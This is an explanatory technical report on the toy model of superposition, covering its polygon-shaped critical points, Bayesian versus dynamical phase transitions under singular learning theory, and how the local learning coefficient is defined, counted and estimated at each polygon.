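# Bayesian and Dynamical Phase Transitions in the Toy Model of Superposition

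## What is the toy model, and what is meant by a phase transition in it?

The toy model of superposition (TMS) is a small neural network for studying how a network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. It takes a list of numbers, compresses it into a shorter list and tries to rebuild the original. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the model. When the shorter list has only two entries, one can draw the network's weights as arrows in the plane, and after training the arrows often point to the corners of a regular polygon. The arrangement can change abruptly from one polygon to another during training. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, asked whether these abrupt changes match the ones that singular learning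 theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics, predicts as the amount of data grows.

### Features, sparsity and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network might represent, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image or a word that refers to a particular person. Elhage and colleagues say they have no definition they fully trust, so they roughly define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They also assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space.

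A two-dimensional space has at most two mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that gives each feature its own perpendicular direction can represent at most two features there. In superposition, the network uses more directions than it has dimensions, so some of them overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature makes others look partly active too.

A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs, as a horizontal edge is absent from most patches of an image. Sparse features rarely occur together, so they interfere little with each other even when their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. With dense features, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four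 features, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### The network and its data

The network computes

f(x, w) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The input x is a list of c numbers, one per feature. W is a grid of weights with r rows and c columns, where r is smaller than c, and b is a list of c further numbers, the biases. The letter w stands for all the adjustable numbers (W, b) together. The calculation has three steps:

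1. Multiply x by W. This gives the compressed list h = Wx, which has only r entries.
2. For each feature i, take the dot product of h with column Wᵢ and add the bias bᵢ.
3. Apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the rest alone.

The same matrix W compresses the input and expands it again, so column Wᵢ is used both to map feature i into the compressed space and to recover it. The column's length measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and the angle between two columns determines how much their features interfere. Chen and colleagues concentrate on r = 2 and c = 6, so the model has twelve weights and six biases, and the columns of W can be drawn as six arrows in a plane.

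The model's interesting behavior depends on the ReLU, which sets negative outputs to zero at step 3. Interference that pushes an inactive feature below zero therefore adds no error. Without the ReLU, the network could do no better than principal component analysis, which keeps the few most important directions and discards the rest.

In the original set-up (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues study the high-sparsity extreme, where each input has exactly one active feature, chosen uniformly at random from the c features, with a size μ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The population loss L(w) is the squared reconstruction error ‖x − f(x, w)‖² averaged over this distribution, with all features weighted equally. The original data also includes inputs where every feature is zero, on which any positive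 bias produces an error. Chen and colleagues' data has no such inputs, so positive biases avoid that penalty.

### One reconstruction by hand

In an example with four features and two dimensions, the first and third features point in opposite directions along the horizontal axis, and the second and fourth do the same along the vertical axis. Every arrow has length 1 and every bias is zero. If feature 1 is active at size 0.6, then x = (0.6, 0, 0, 0) and the compressed list is h = (0.6, 0).

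| Feature | Column of W | Column · h | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The output equals the input. By symmetry, the same holds for any single active feature of any size, so two dimensions can represent four features with no error. The scheme fails only when opposite features are active together, which never happens in the one-feature data. For example, with x = (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0), the two features partly cancel, h is (0.2, 0), the output is (0.2, 0, 0, 0), and the squared error is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

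With six features, the last two can be left out by giving them columns of length zero and negative biases. The network then outputs zero for them, so an input with feature 5 or 6 at size μ has a loss of μ², which averages 1/3. A third of inputs are of this kind, so the population loss is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or about 0.111.

Adding a fifth arrow does not automatically reduce the error. Suppose it has length 1 and sits halfway between the first two, with all biases still zero. When feature 5 is active at size μ, the network outputs the correct value for it but also outputs about 0.71μ for each of features 1 and 2. The squared error is μ², the same as if feature 5 were left out. Features 1 and 2 also each trigger a false output for feature 5, so the total error is twice what it would be without the fifth arrow. To reduce the error, the network has to move all the arrows, use negative biases to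 cut off small overlaps, and lengthen the arrows to make up for what the biases subtract. The regular pentagon and hexagon are arrangements of this kind.

### Training, plateaus and saddles

Training adjusts w in small steps to reduce the loss. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves w in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes each step slightly noisy.

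A critical point is a value of w at which the gradient of the population loss is zero. At a minimum, no small change in w lowers the loss. At a saddle, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as the ground does at a mountain pass. Training steps shrink as w approaches either kind of point, and the loss curve flattens into a plateau.

A two-parameter example shows why a saddle produces a plateau followed by a sudden drop in the loss. Let the loss be (u² − v²)/2 and the gradient descent step size be 0.01, so that each step multiplies v by 1.01. Starting from u = 0 and v = 0.001, v takes about 694 steps to reach 1, by which time the loss has fallen by 0.5. Halfway through those steps, the loss has fallen by only 0.0005. The drop looks sudden on a graph, but it involves no discontinuity.

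Larger networks can behave the same way. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), a deep network with very small initial weights starts near the saddle at the origin and stays there until it finds an escape direction, and then the loss falls suddenly. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) surveys work in which training passes through a series of saddles and the network's complexity appears to grow from one to the next. This pattern has been proved for linear networks and for some two-layer networks on special data, but it is an open question whether it holds for deeper networks over a full course of training.

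### Prior, posterior and sample size

SGD ends with one value of w. Bayesian statistics instead assigns a probability to every possible w and revises those probabilities in the light of data. The prior is the distribution before any data arrives, and Chen and colleagues use a standard normal distribution, which favours small weights and biases. The posterior is the distribution after n examples, where n is the sample size. It is proportional to

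φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)),

where φ is the prior and Lₙ(w) measures how badly w fits the n examples. Chen and colleagues treat the reconstruction error as normally distributed noise, which makes Lₙ a constant plus half the average squared error. Their population loss L(w) omits the half, so anyone converting losses into posterior weight has to keep track of it.

Because n multiplies the fit in the exponent, small differences in fit become decisive as data accumulates. If two parameters have equal prior probability and their Lₙ differs by 0.02, the one with the lower Lₙ is 1.2 times as probable after 10 examples and nearly 500 million times as probable after 1,000.

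The best-fitting parameter can lie outside the region with the most posterior probability, because a region's posterior probability also depends on its prior probability. Suppose region A has 1,000 times as much prior probability as region B, but its loss per sample is 0.02 higher throughout. At n = 100, A has about 135 times B's posterior weight. Their weights are equal near n = 345, and by n = 600 B has about 160 times A's weight. In actual regions, the loss varies from point to point, and the share of each region that still fits well shrinks as n grows. The local free energy accounts for this.

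Such jumps occur in models that statisticians call singular, in which different parameters can compute the same function. The TMS is one of these models. Rotating all six arrows by the same angle leaves every dot product between them unchanged, so the network computes the same function. For a feature with a zero-length column, a bias of −0.5 and a bias of −5 both give an output of zero. In a regular (non-singular) model, the posterior settles into a narrowing bell curve around one best parameter. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT) for singular models. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) summarises the theory as showing that the posterior of a singular model can sit in one region of parameter space below a critical sample size and jump to a different region above it.

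### Three senses of "phase transition"

In physics, a phase transition is a change in a system's equilibrium state as a control parameter, such as temperature, passes a critical value. Papers on the toy model of superposition use the term for three different events.

In one sense, a phase transition is an abrupt change in which weights give the lowest loss as the experimenter varies the data or the size of the network. Elhage and colleagues studied the smallest case, two features in one dimension, where the network can either store one feature and ignore the other or store both as an opposite pair. Suppose both features matter equally and each is active with probability p. Ignoring one feature, with its bias set to its average value, gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. The opposite pair fails only when both features are active, and its loss is p²/3. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, so as p rises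 past that value the best solution switches abruptly from storing the pair to ignoring a feature. Elhage and colleagues mapped such switches over a range of sparsities and relative importances, both by calculation and by training ten networks for each setting, and the two maps agreed on a sharp boundary. They used "phase change" to mean only a discontinuous change, without requiring an infinitely large system as physicists do.

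In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) work much closer to that limit, with 10,000 features of which 50 are active on average. They vary r, the width of the compressed space. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one whose arrows have appreciable length and one whose arrows have almost none, even though all the features are statistically identical. As the width grows, the share of features in the first group rises smoothly, reaching 100% at a critical width. This transition is continuous, unlike the sudden switch in the two-feature case. The critical width is roughly proportional to the number of active features, with a logarithmic correction, so the transition happens at a smaller width when the data is sparser.

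The 2022 transitions do not depend on sample size. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier study covered only unlimited data in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers. Guo and colleagues likewise compare networks at the end of training, one for each width.

The architecture and the data distribution now stay fixed, and only the sample size n grows. Chen and colleagues divide parameter space into regions, called phases, each dominated by one critical point. A Bayesian phase transition from phase α to phase β occurs at the critical sample size where β overtakes α in posterior probability. Neither phase has to be the most probable overall. Chen and colleagues set aside jumps in the posterior caused by changes to the prior or the data distribution.

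A phase transition can also be a drop in the loss between plateaus during training. Here the dataset stays fixed too, and SGD moves a single point w in parameter space. Chen and colleagues define a dynamical transition from α to β as a stretch of training in which w goes from near one critical point to near another without coming near a third in between. Elhage and colleagues had already seen similar events. They tracked the fraction of a dimension that the network devoted to each feature (one half for each member of an opposite pair, for example). In one run in which every feature ended up in such a pair, some features jumped between fractions and changed places along the way, and the loss fell suddenly when they did. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these.

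The term "phase transition" is furthest from its physical meaning when it describes the training event. Increasing the sample size n reshapes the posterior, much as heating changes which state of water is stable. During training, the loss surface stays fixed and the model's parameters move across it. Chen and colleagues note that the Bayesian notion has a precise mathematical definition in SLT, while the formal status of the sudden drops in loss that many researchers had reported in deep learning was unclear.

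### What Chen and colleagues set out to test

The rest of this report focuses on how jumps in the posterior relate to drops in the loss during training, with transitions driven by sparsity or width kept in the background. There is no obvious reason for the two to agree. The posterior at a given n depends on the fit and size of every region of parameter space, however far apart the regions are, and not on any earlier state. SGD moves step by step from its current position, so a high barrier between two regions may prevent a transition that occurs easily in the posterior. The number of examples and the number of training steps are also different quantities.

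SLT predicts that the posterior concentrates on simple solutions at small n, even if their loss is high, and shifts to more complex solutions with lower loss as n grows. Complexity here means the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of nearly equally good parameters shrinks around a point. With two dimensions and six features, the TMS is small enough for researchers to calculate the loss exactly, identify many of the critical points, and sample from the posterior to compare it with the theory.

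Chen and colleagues asked whether the posterior of this network jumps between polygons at the sample sizes the theory predicts. They also asked whether the plateaus of SGD lie at the same polygons, and whether training moves through them toward lower loss and higher complexity. These questions led them to the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that for every dynamical transition in training there is a Bayesian phase transition between the same two phases. A drop in training from α to β would count against the hypothesis if the posterior did not pass from α to β at any sample size.

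The same concern arises for networks of any size. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, has a section on which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

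## Which feature configurations are critical points of the loss?

The population loss of the toy model has a formula when each input has one active feature. An input is then a feature i and a size μ, so the average over all inputs reduces to six short integrals over μ, one for each feature. Most neural networks have no such formula because the loss averages over a data distribution that has no formula itself. Chen and colleagues used the toy model's formula to find critical points.

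### The loss as a formula

When feature i is active at size μ, the compressed list is μWᵢ and output j is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). Output i ought to equal μ, and the other five outputs ought to be zero. The loss therefore splits into two sums:

L(w) = (1/c) [ Σᵢ ∫₀¹ (μ − ReLU(μ‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² dμ + Σ_{i≠j} ∫₀¹ ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)² dμ ]

The first sum is the self-reconstruction error, the gap between each feature and the network's copy of it. The second is the interference.

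The ReLU is the only awkward part. The expression inside it is a straight line in μ, so it is positive on a single stretch between 0 and 1, and one can drop the ReLU and integrate over that stretch alone. Output j "fires" for the sizes in the stretch. Chen and colleagues work through the cases and multiply the loss by 3c (18 for six features) to clear the fractions. They call the result the TMS potential, H = 3c·L. For an interference term, write g for the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ and b for the bias of output j:

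| Bias b | Overlap g | Output j fires when | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| b ≤ 0 | g > −b | μ is above −b/g | (g + b)³/g |
| b ≤ 0 | g ≤ −b | never | 0 |
| b > 0 | g ≥ −b | always | g² + 3gb + 3b² |
| b > 0 | g < −b | μ is below −b/g | −b³/g |

The self-reconstruction term depends on the squared length s = ‖Wᵢ‖² and the bias b = bᵢ. If b is positive, the term is (1 − s)² − 3(1 − s)b + 3b². If b lies between −s and 0, small values of the feature do not activate the output, and the term is the same expression plus b³/s² + b³/s. If b is below −s, or the column has length zero and b is not positive, the output never responds to its own feature and the term is 1. So a feature that the network ignores adds 1 to H, or 1/18 to L.

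A replication note published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues had already used the trick of shrinking the range of integration, for two features in one dimension and without biases. Even with a formula for the loss, though, finding its minimum is difficult. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) contains nearly the same one-feature loss for a network of any width, with some features more frequent than others, but does not solve for the best W and b. Chen and colleagues get further by restricting themselves to two dimensions and looking for symmetric arrangements.

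### Symmetries

Rotating or reflecting all six columns together does not change the loss, so every critical point with a non-zero column lies on a circle of critical points with the same loss. Swapping features also leaves the loss unchanged, provided each bias moves with its column. Six labelled features can be placed around a hexagon in 120 different orders, up to rotation, so the hexagon configuration corresponds to 120 separate circles in parameter space.

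Chen and colleagues remove the rotation by describing each configuration with its column lengths, the angles between neighbouring columns and the biases. With six features, this leaves 17 free numbers instead of 18, because the angles must add up to 360°.

### The standard k-gon

In a standard k-gon, k columns have the same length l and the same bias b ≤ 0, with an angle of 360°/k between neighboring columns. The other c − k columns have length zero and any negative bias. Only particular values of l and b give a critical point.

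By symmetry every vertex contributes the same amount to H. For k from 5 to 8, only the two adjacent vertices are less than 90° away, so a vertex's output can receive interference from those two alone. With s = l² and γ = cos(360°/k), the cost of one vertex is

h(s, b) = 2(sγ + b)³/(sγ) + (1 − s)² − 3(1 − s)b + 3b² + b³/s² + b³/s.

The polygon is a critical point if the slope of h is zero in both s and b. The angles need no equation of their own. Each of them affects H in the same way, and their sum is fixed, so widening one and narrowing another changes nothing to first order. Chen and colleagues solved the two slope equations numerically:

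| k | Length l | Bias b |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.17046 | −0.28230 |
| 6 | 1.32053 | −0.61814 |
| 7 | 1.44839 | −0.96691 |
| 8 | 1.55045 | −1.29119 |

As the polygon gains vertices, the columns get longer and the biases decrease. In the pentagon, adjacent columns overlap by 1.370 × 0.309 = 0.423. With a bias of −0.282, a feature therefore produces a nonzero output for its neighbours only when its size is above 0.282/0.423, or about 0.67. But the bias also distorts the feature's own output, which is zero for sizes below 0.21, 0.40 at size 0.5, and 1.09 at size 1. The hexagon has the same defects in a stronger form, since it outputs zero for every feature smaller than 0.35.

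### The losses for six features

For the square, the two ignored features each add 1 to H, so the formula gives H = 2 and L = 2/18 = 1/9 ≈ 0.1111, which matches the hand calculation.

For the pentagon, the cost of one vertex follows from putting s = 1.36998 and b = −0.28230 into h. The interference part is 2 × 0.14105³/0.42335 = 0.01326. The five self-reconstruction terms are

0.13688 − 0.31333 + 0.23908 − 0.01199 − 0.01642 = 0.03422.

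Each vertex contributes 0.04748 to H, and the five together contribute 0.23738, calculated before rounding. The sixth feature adds 1, so H = 1.23738 and L = 0.06874.

In the hexagon, each vertex contributes 0.0375 of interference and 0.1071 of self-reconstruction error. All six features are represented, so the six vertices account for all of H, which is 0.86746, and L = 0.04819. The error per represented feature is about three times as large as in the pentagon, but the pentagon ignores the sixth feature and incurs its full loss, so the hexagon has the lower total loss.

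An ignored feature can be made slightly cheaper. If its column has length zero and its bias is positive, its output is the constant b whatever the input. That constant is an error of 3b² in H for each of the other five features, and for the feature's own inputs the term is 1 − 3b + 3b². The total is

1 − 3b + 18b²,

which is smallest at b = 1/12, where it equals 0.875. The value 1/12 is the feature's average over all inputs, because it is active a sixth of the time with an average size of one half. For c features the best constant is 1/(2c).

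Each superscript plus marks an ignored feature with a positive bias, so a 4⁺-gon is a square in which one of the two ignored features has a bias of 1/12. Each plus lowers H by 0.125. The 4⁺-gon has H = 1.875 and L = 0.10417, and the 5⁺-gon has H = 1.11238 and L = 0.06180.

### The eighteen known families

Squares have a second kind of variant, marked by a superscript minus for each vertex whose bias is so negative that its output is always zero. This requires l² < −b for that column, and the lost feature adds 1 to the loss. A 4⁻-gon therefore stores only three features, and a square with four minuses outputs zero on every input, apart from any constants from positive biases.

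Chen and colleagues have seen minuses (silenced vertices) only on squares, and the formula suggests why. The vertices of a square are at right angles, have zero bias and do not interfere, so silencing one does not affect the others. In a pentagon, the length and bias of each vertex balance the interference with its two neighbours. Silencing one vertex removes part of that interference, so the old lengths and biases of the remaining vertices are no longer stationary.

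With six features, a square can have zero to two pluses and zero to four minuses, which makes 15 families. The 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon bring the total to 18. For a square with σ pluses and φ minuses, H = 2 + φ − σ/8, so its loss is one of these:

| Minuses | No plus | One plus | Two pluses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1111 | 0.1042 | 0.0972 |
| 1 | 0.1667 | 0.1597 | 0.1528 |
| 2 | 0.2222 | 0.2153 | 0.2083 |
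| 3 | 0.2778 | 0.2708 | 0.2639 |
| 4 | 0.3333 | 0.3264 | 0.3194 |

All fifteen losses are above the pentagon's 0.0687. The loss changes eight times as much between adjacent rows as between adjacent columns, because losing a stored feature changes the loss far more than guessing the average of an unstored one.

The families that mix pluses and minuses are critical points only if their columns sum to zero, a condition that Chen and colleagues leave out of their definition. An output with a positive bias fires on every input, so it responds as soon as its column moves away from zero. The gradient of H with respect to that column is 3b times the sum of all the other columns, where b is the positive bias. In a complete regular polygon, this sum is zero. In a 4⁺⁻-gon, however, the definition lets the silent vertex have any length below √(−b), where b is now that vertex's negative bias. If its length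 is 0.5, the columns sum to a vector of length 0.5, and the gradient of H with respect to the plus column has size 3 × (1/12) × 0.5 = 0.125. This is small but nonzero, and corresponds to about 0.007 in L. The columns do cancel if, for instance, the silent one has length 1 and a bias below −1. The losses in the table hold either way.

### Dead features and flat directions

In the standard pentagon, the sixth column has length zero and a negative bias. Changing this column slightly does not change H. Output 6 stays at zero because its bias outweighs any small overlap. When feature 6 is active, the other five outputs also stay at zero, because their biases are −0.282 and a short column cannot push them above zero. Near the pentagon, H therefore equals the potential of a five-feature network plus 1, and does not depend on W₆ or b₆.

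The gradient on these three numbers is therefore exactly zero, and it stays zero over a region of parameter space. It is zero for every input as well as on average, so SGD noise does not move them either. Such a feature is dead, and training cannot revive it while the other columns stay where they are. Chen and colleagues show that the loss curves upward in the remaining directions, apart from rotation, so the pentagon is a local minimum that is flat in some directions. The hexagon has lower loss, but no small step from the pentagon reduces the loss.

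In this region, the maximum length of W₆ depends on its direction. If W₆ points straight at a vertex, it activates that vertex's output once its length exceeds 0.282/1.170, about 0.24. If it points midway between two vertices, its length can reach about 0.30. Its bias must also be negative enough to keep output 6 inactive. The informal guide by Chen and colleagues allows lengths up to √0.282, about 0.53, which is too large because a column that long would cause interference in most directions.

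A plus removes this freedom. In the 5⁺-gon, output 6 fires on every input, so moving its bias away from 1/12 or its column away from zero raises the loss. All three directions that are flat in the 5-gon are curved in the 5⁺-gon, so the two have different learning coefficients even though their plots look the same.

Unused columns have less freedom in a square than in a pentagon. The square's vertices have zero bias, so any overlap with an unused column makes them fire when that column's feature is active. An unused column of length l adds l² to H, whatever its direction. The gradient is zero at l = 0, but the loss curves upward from there, so only the unused bias can vary without changing the loss. Each minus in the notation marks a silent vertex, whose column can take any direction at 90° or more from the live columns, as long as it is short enough. This column can also shrink to zero, so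 a 4⁻-gon may look like three arrows in a T. If two adjacent vertices are silent, a quarter of the plane is empty, and unused columns with negative biases can move around in it.

Dead features also turn up in practice. Neubauer and Assis trained networks with six inputs and two hidden dimensions, using 200 random seeds at each of a range of sparsities. Runs that started from a noisy square often ended with at least one dead output. Columns that began short with a strongly negative bias stayed stuck, and Neubauer and Assis think this is the main reason these runs had a higher average loss than runs started from a hexagon. Their active features always have size 1, unlike those of Chen and colleagues, but an output that never fires has a zero gradient under either kind of data.

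### How complete is the list?

Chen and colleagues prove that their polygons are critical points but note that they have not ruled out others. One critical point missing from the eighteen has every column equal to zero and every bias equal to 1/12, so the network always outputs the average input. The gradient on each bias is zero because 1/12 is the best constant, and the gradient on each column is zero because all the other columns are zero. At this point H = 6 × 0.875 = 5.25 and L = 0.2917. It is a saddle, since lengthening a single column lowers the loss, and training may never linger there. But a plateau or a cluster of posterior samples could in principle belong to an unlisted critical point, and this is more likely at high loss, where the list is sparsest.

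The results about the polygons also vary with k. For c = 5, 6, 7 and 8, the polygon that uses every column is non-degenerate, meaning the loss has nonzero curvature in every direction except rotation. These polygons remain critical points when there are spare features, and the only new flat directions come from the unused columns.

The square is harder to analyze because the loss is not twice differentiable there. Take two adjacent columns of length 1 with zero biases. If the angle between them shrinks from 90° by a small amount ε (in radians), their overlap is about ε, each feature activates the other's output, and together they add about 2ε² to H. If the angle grows by ε, they add nothing. The slope is zero from both sides, so the square is still a critical point, but the curvature jumps from 4 to 0. Anything computed from second derivatives then depends on the direction of approach. Chen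 and colleagues have no theoretical learning coefficients for the squares with six features and rely on numerical estimates.

Less is settled for more than eight features. Chen and colleagues searched for regular polygons that use all c columns. They found one for every multiple of 4 up to 204, but none for any other c from 9 to 203. They conjecture that both patterns continue.

Chen and colleagues searched only polygons in which every pair of columns less than 90° apart interferes. Without that restriction, a regular 9-gon is also a critical point. With γ = cos 40°, both slopes of the vertex cost h are zero at a length of about 1.617 and a bias of about −1.542. Columns 80° apart then overlap by only 0.454, which is too little to overcome the bias, so they never interfere and the formula for h still applies. The 9-gon's H is about 3.87, worse than the 3.77 for an octagon with one feature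 left out. The negative result therefore holds for the polygons that Chen and colleagues defined, but it does not rule out regular polygons in general.

For six features, another hexagon has columns of length √2 and biases of −1. Neubauer and Assis used it as their best solution for very sparse data. It reconstructs their inputs perfectly, because an active feature of size 1 gives 2 − 1 = 1 at its own output and 1 − 1 = 0 at its neighbours. Zhongtian Chen told them that the classification had left it out because it lies on a boundary where the potential is not analytic. When feature sizes are uniformly distributed, this hexagon is not a critical point, because raising its biases lowers the loss. It then has H = 1.5 and L = 0.0833, well above 0.0482. The best hexagon therefore depends on how the feature sizes are distributed.

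*Spectral Superposition* (2026) explains why regular shapes appear. Trained toy models use nearly all of their capacity, meaning that the fractions of a dimension given to the features add up to nearly the number of dimensions available. Assuming that the two are exactly equal, the paper proves that the features divide into tight frames, which are sets of vectors that cover their space evenly in all directions. A regular polygon is a tight frame in the plane. The assumption does not determine which polygon appears, because the fractions add up to 2 for the square (4 × 1/2), the pentagon (5 × 2/5) and the hexagon (6 × 1/3). Deciding between them still requires comparing their losses and, when data is limited, their complexity.

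## What is the local learning coefficient, and what is its value at each polygon?

A polygon's posterior probability depends on both its loss and its local learning coefficient, λ. Watanabe defined a learning coefficient for a whole model. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau, Furman and colleagues defined the version for a single point and built an estimator for it.

### Volume near a minimum

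Take a local minimum w* of the loss, a small ball around it, and a tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of those parameters in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. For small ε, Watanabe's theory gives

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant and m is a whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and making the tolerance 100 times stricter divides the volume by 100^λ. A larger λ therefore means that good parameters run out faster.

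Some examples with two parameters, u and v, each between −1 and 1, show what the exponent depends on. The square of possible (u, v) values has area 4.

| Loss | Best points | V(ε) for small ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | a single point | πε | 1 |
| u² | a line | 4√ε | 1/2 |
| u²v² | two crossing lines | 2√ε · (2 + log(1/ε)) | 1/2, with m = 2 |
| u²v⁴ | two crossing lines | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 1/4 |

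The bowl u² + v² is the regular case, where λ is half the number of parameters. Making the bowl steeper does not change λ. For 100u² + v² the area is πε/10, so only the constant c changes. In the valley u², one of the two parameters has no effect on the loss, and λ falls to 1/2. The loss u²v⁴ has the same minima as u²v², but it rises only as the fourth power of v near the line v = 0, so λ falls further. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the loss is within tolerance on about 19% of the square for u²v⁴, 1% for the valley and 0.008% for the bowl.

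For a product of even powers such as u²v⁴, λ is one divided by the largest power. Watanabe's theory covers any analytic loss (one that a power series describes near each point) by changing variables until the loss takes this form. The change of variables relies on a theorem from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities, which also implies that λ is always rational.

Lau and colleagues interpret λ as a measure of complexity because halving an already small tolerance adds λ bits to the information needed to specify a good parameter. They also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Curvature-based measures of flatness lack this property, so rescaling the weights can change them.

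The local learning coefficient λ measures complexity relative to a particular model. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single parameter w and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 0 the model outputs the lookup table, and the loss near that point rises only as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. At w = 1 the model outputs the identity, and λ is 1/2. By this measure, the lookup table is simpler than the identity in this model.

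### Counting directions at the pentagon and hexagon

A critical point is minimally singular if, in suitable coordinates, the loss near it is a constant plus the sum of the squares of q coordinates, and does not depend on the others. Parameters within the tolerance ε have these q coordinates inside a ball of radius about √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(q/2), while the other coordinates range freely. So λ = q/2, half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The bowl and the valley are minimally singular, but u²v² and u²v⁴ are not.

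At the hexagon with six features, only rotating all the columns together leaves the loss unchanged. The loss rises in the other 17 of the 18 directions, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5.

At the pentagon, the three parameters of the unused feature are also free. This leaves 18 − 1 − 3 = 14 directions that are not free, so λ = 14/2 = 7.

In the 5⁺-gon, changing any of those three parameters raises the loss. Changing the unused feature's bias by δ adds 18δ² to the TMS potential H. Giving the column a length l makes output 6 respond to the five other features, which adds about 3.42l², but it also brings output 6 closer to its own feature, which subtracts 1.75l². The net increase is about 1.67l², so the column stays at zero. Only the rotation remains free, so λ = 8.5. Chen and colleagues computed the matrix of second derivatives at the 5⁺-gon and found exactly one zero eigenvalue, which confirms this.

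| Critical point | Free directions | Directions in which the loss rises | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 1 | 17 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 1 | 17 | 8.5 |

The local learning coefficient depends on how many parameters the loss constrains, which often increases with the number of stored features but is a different quantity. The 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon store the same five features, but their coefficients differ by 1.5. The hexagon stores one more feature than the 5⁺-gon but has the same coefficient.

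The same count gives a standard k-gon a coefficient of (3k − 1)/2 for k from 5 to 8, which is 7, 8.5, 10 and 11.5. Each extra vertex adds 1.5 because it fixes two weights and a bias. An unused feature with a negative bias adds nothing, so the coefficient doesn't depend on how many such features there are.

### Why the square is harder

The curvature at the square depends on the direction of approach, so for four features Chen and colleagues divided the square's neighbourhood into pieces on which the loss is smooth and counted directions within each piece. This gave them the values 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5.

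The values in the list depend on how many pairs interfere. With four features there are 12 parameters, which, apart from the rotation, are four lengths, four biases and three independent angles. If the biases are slightly negative and the overlaps between columns are smaller in size than the biases, no pair interferes and the angles do not matter. That leaves eight directions, which gives a coefficient of 4. Each interfering pair makes one more angle matter. The four angles between neighboring columns add up to 360°, so at most three can be below 90°, and the count runs from 8 to 11 directions.

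Silencing vertices reduces the number of parameter directions that change the loss. For a square with one silent vertex, Chen and colleagues find values of λ from 3 to 4.5. With two silent vertices, the values run from 2 to 3.5 if those vertices are adjacent and from 2.5 to 4 if they are opposite. With three, they run from 1 to 2.5. With all four silent, the network outputs zero for all nearby parameters, so the loss is constant and λ is 0.

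With more than four features there are more pieces, because an unused column near zero interferes with different vertices depending on its direction. Chen and colleagues do not determine these coefficients, although an appendix table lists values for five features, including the same 4 to 5.5 for the standard square.

The volume definition, however, needs no second derivatives, and applying it directly gives one number for the standard square. In the piece where no pair interferes, the angles can vary freely only while each overlap stays smaller than the size of the bias. A loss within ε of the minimum keeps the biases to about √ε, so the angles are also confined to about √ε. In a two-parameter version, the loss is b² and only points with |g| < |b| belong to the piece. The area within tolerance is then 2ε rather than a multiple of √ε, so the exponent is 1 even though only b appears in the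 loss.

The same reasoning applies to the other pieces, so all 11 directions count and λ = 5.5 for the square with four features. With six features, each unused column adds two directions because it has to stay at zero. Only the rotation and the two unused biases are free. That leaves 15 directions and λ = 7.5, higher than the pentagon's 7. Chen and colleagues do not make this calculation, and their sampling estimates for the squares are well below 7.5.

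The definition of λ applies to a local minimum, and some of the squares that combine pluses and minuses are not minima. For example, in a square with one plus and four minuses and every column at length zero, lengthening the plus feature's column to l lowers H by 1.75l², because output 6 starts to reproduce its own feature and has nothing to interfere with. Near such a point, the set of parameters with loss "within ε" includes a region where the loss is lower than at the point itself, so the exponent has no clear meaning.

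### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

For most networks nobody can count directions, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from the loss of randomly perturbed parameters. Suppose one draws parameters near w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the loss per example on n examples and β is a number that controls how strongly the draw favours low loss. If the volume grows as ε^λ, then the excess loss t of a random draw has a probability density proportional to t^(λ−1) · exp(−nβt), and the mean of that density is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore recovers λ:

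λ̂(w*) = nβ · [ average of Lₙ(w) over the draws − Lₙ(w*) ], with β = 1/log n.

In a simple bowl with d parameters, every direction contributes 1/(2nβ) to the average excess loss, so the formula gives d/2. In a valley, the flat directions contribute nothing.

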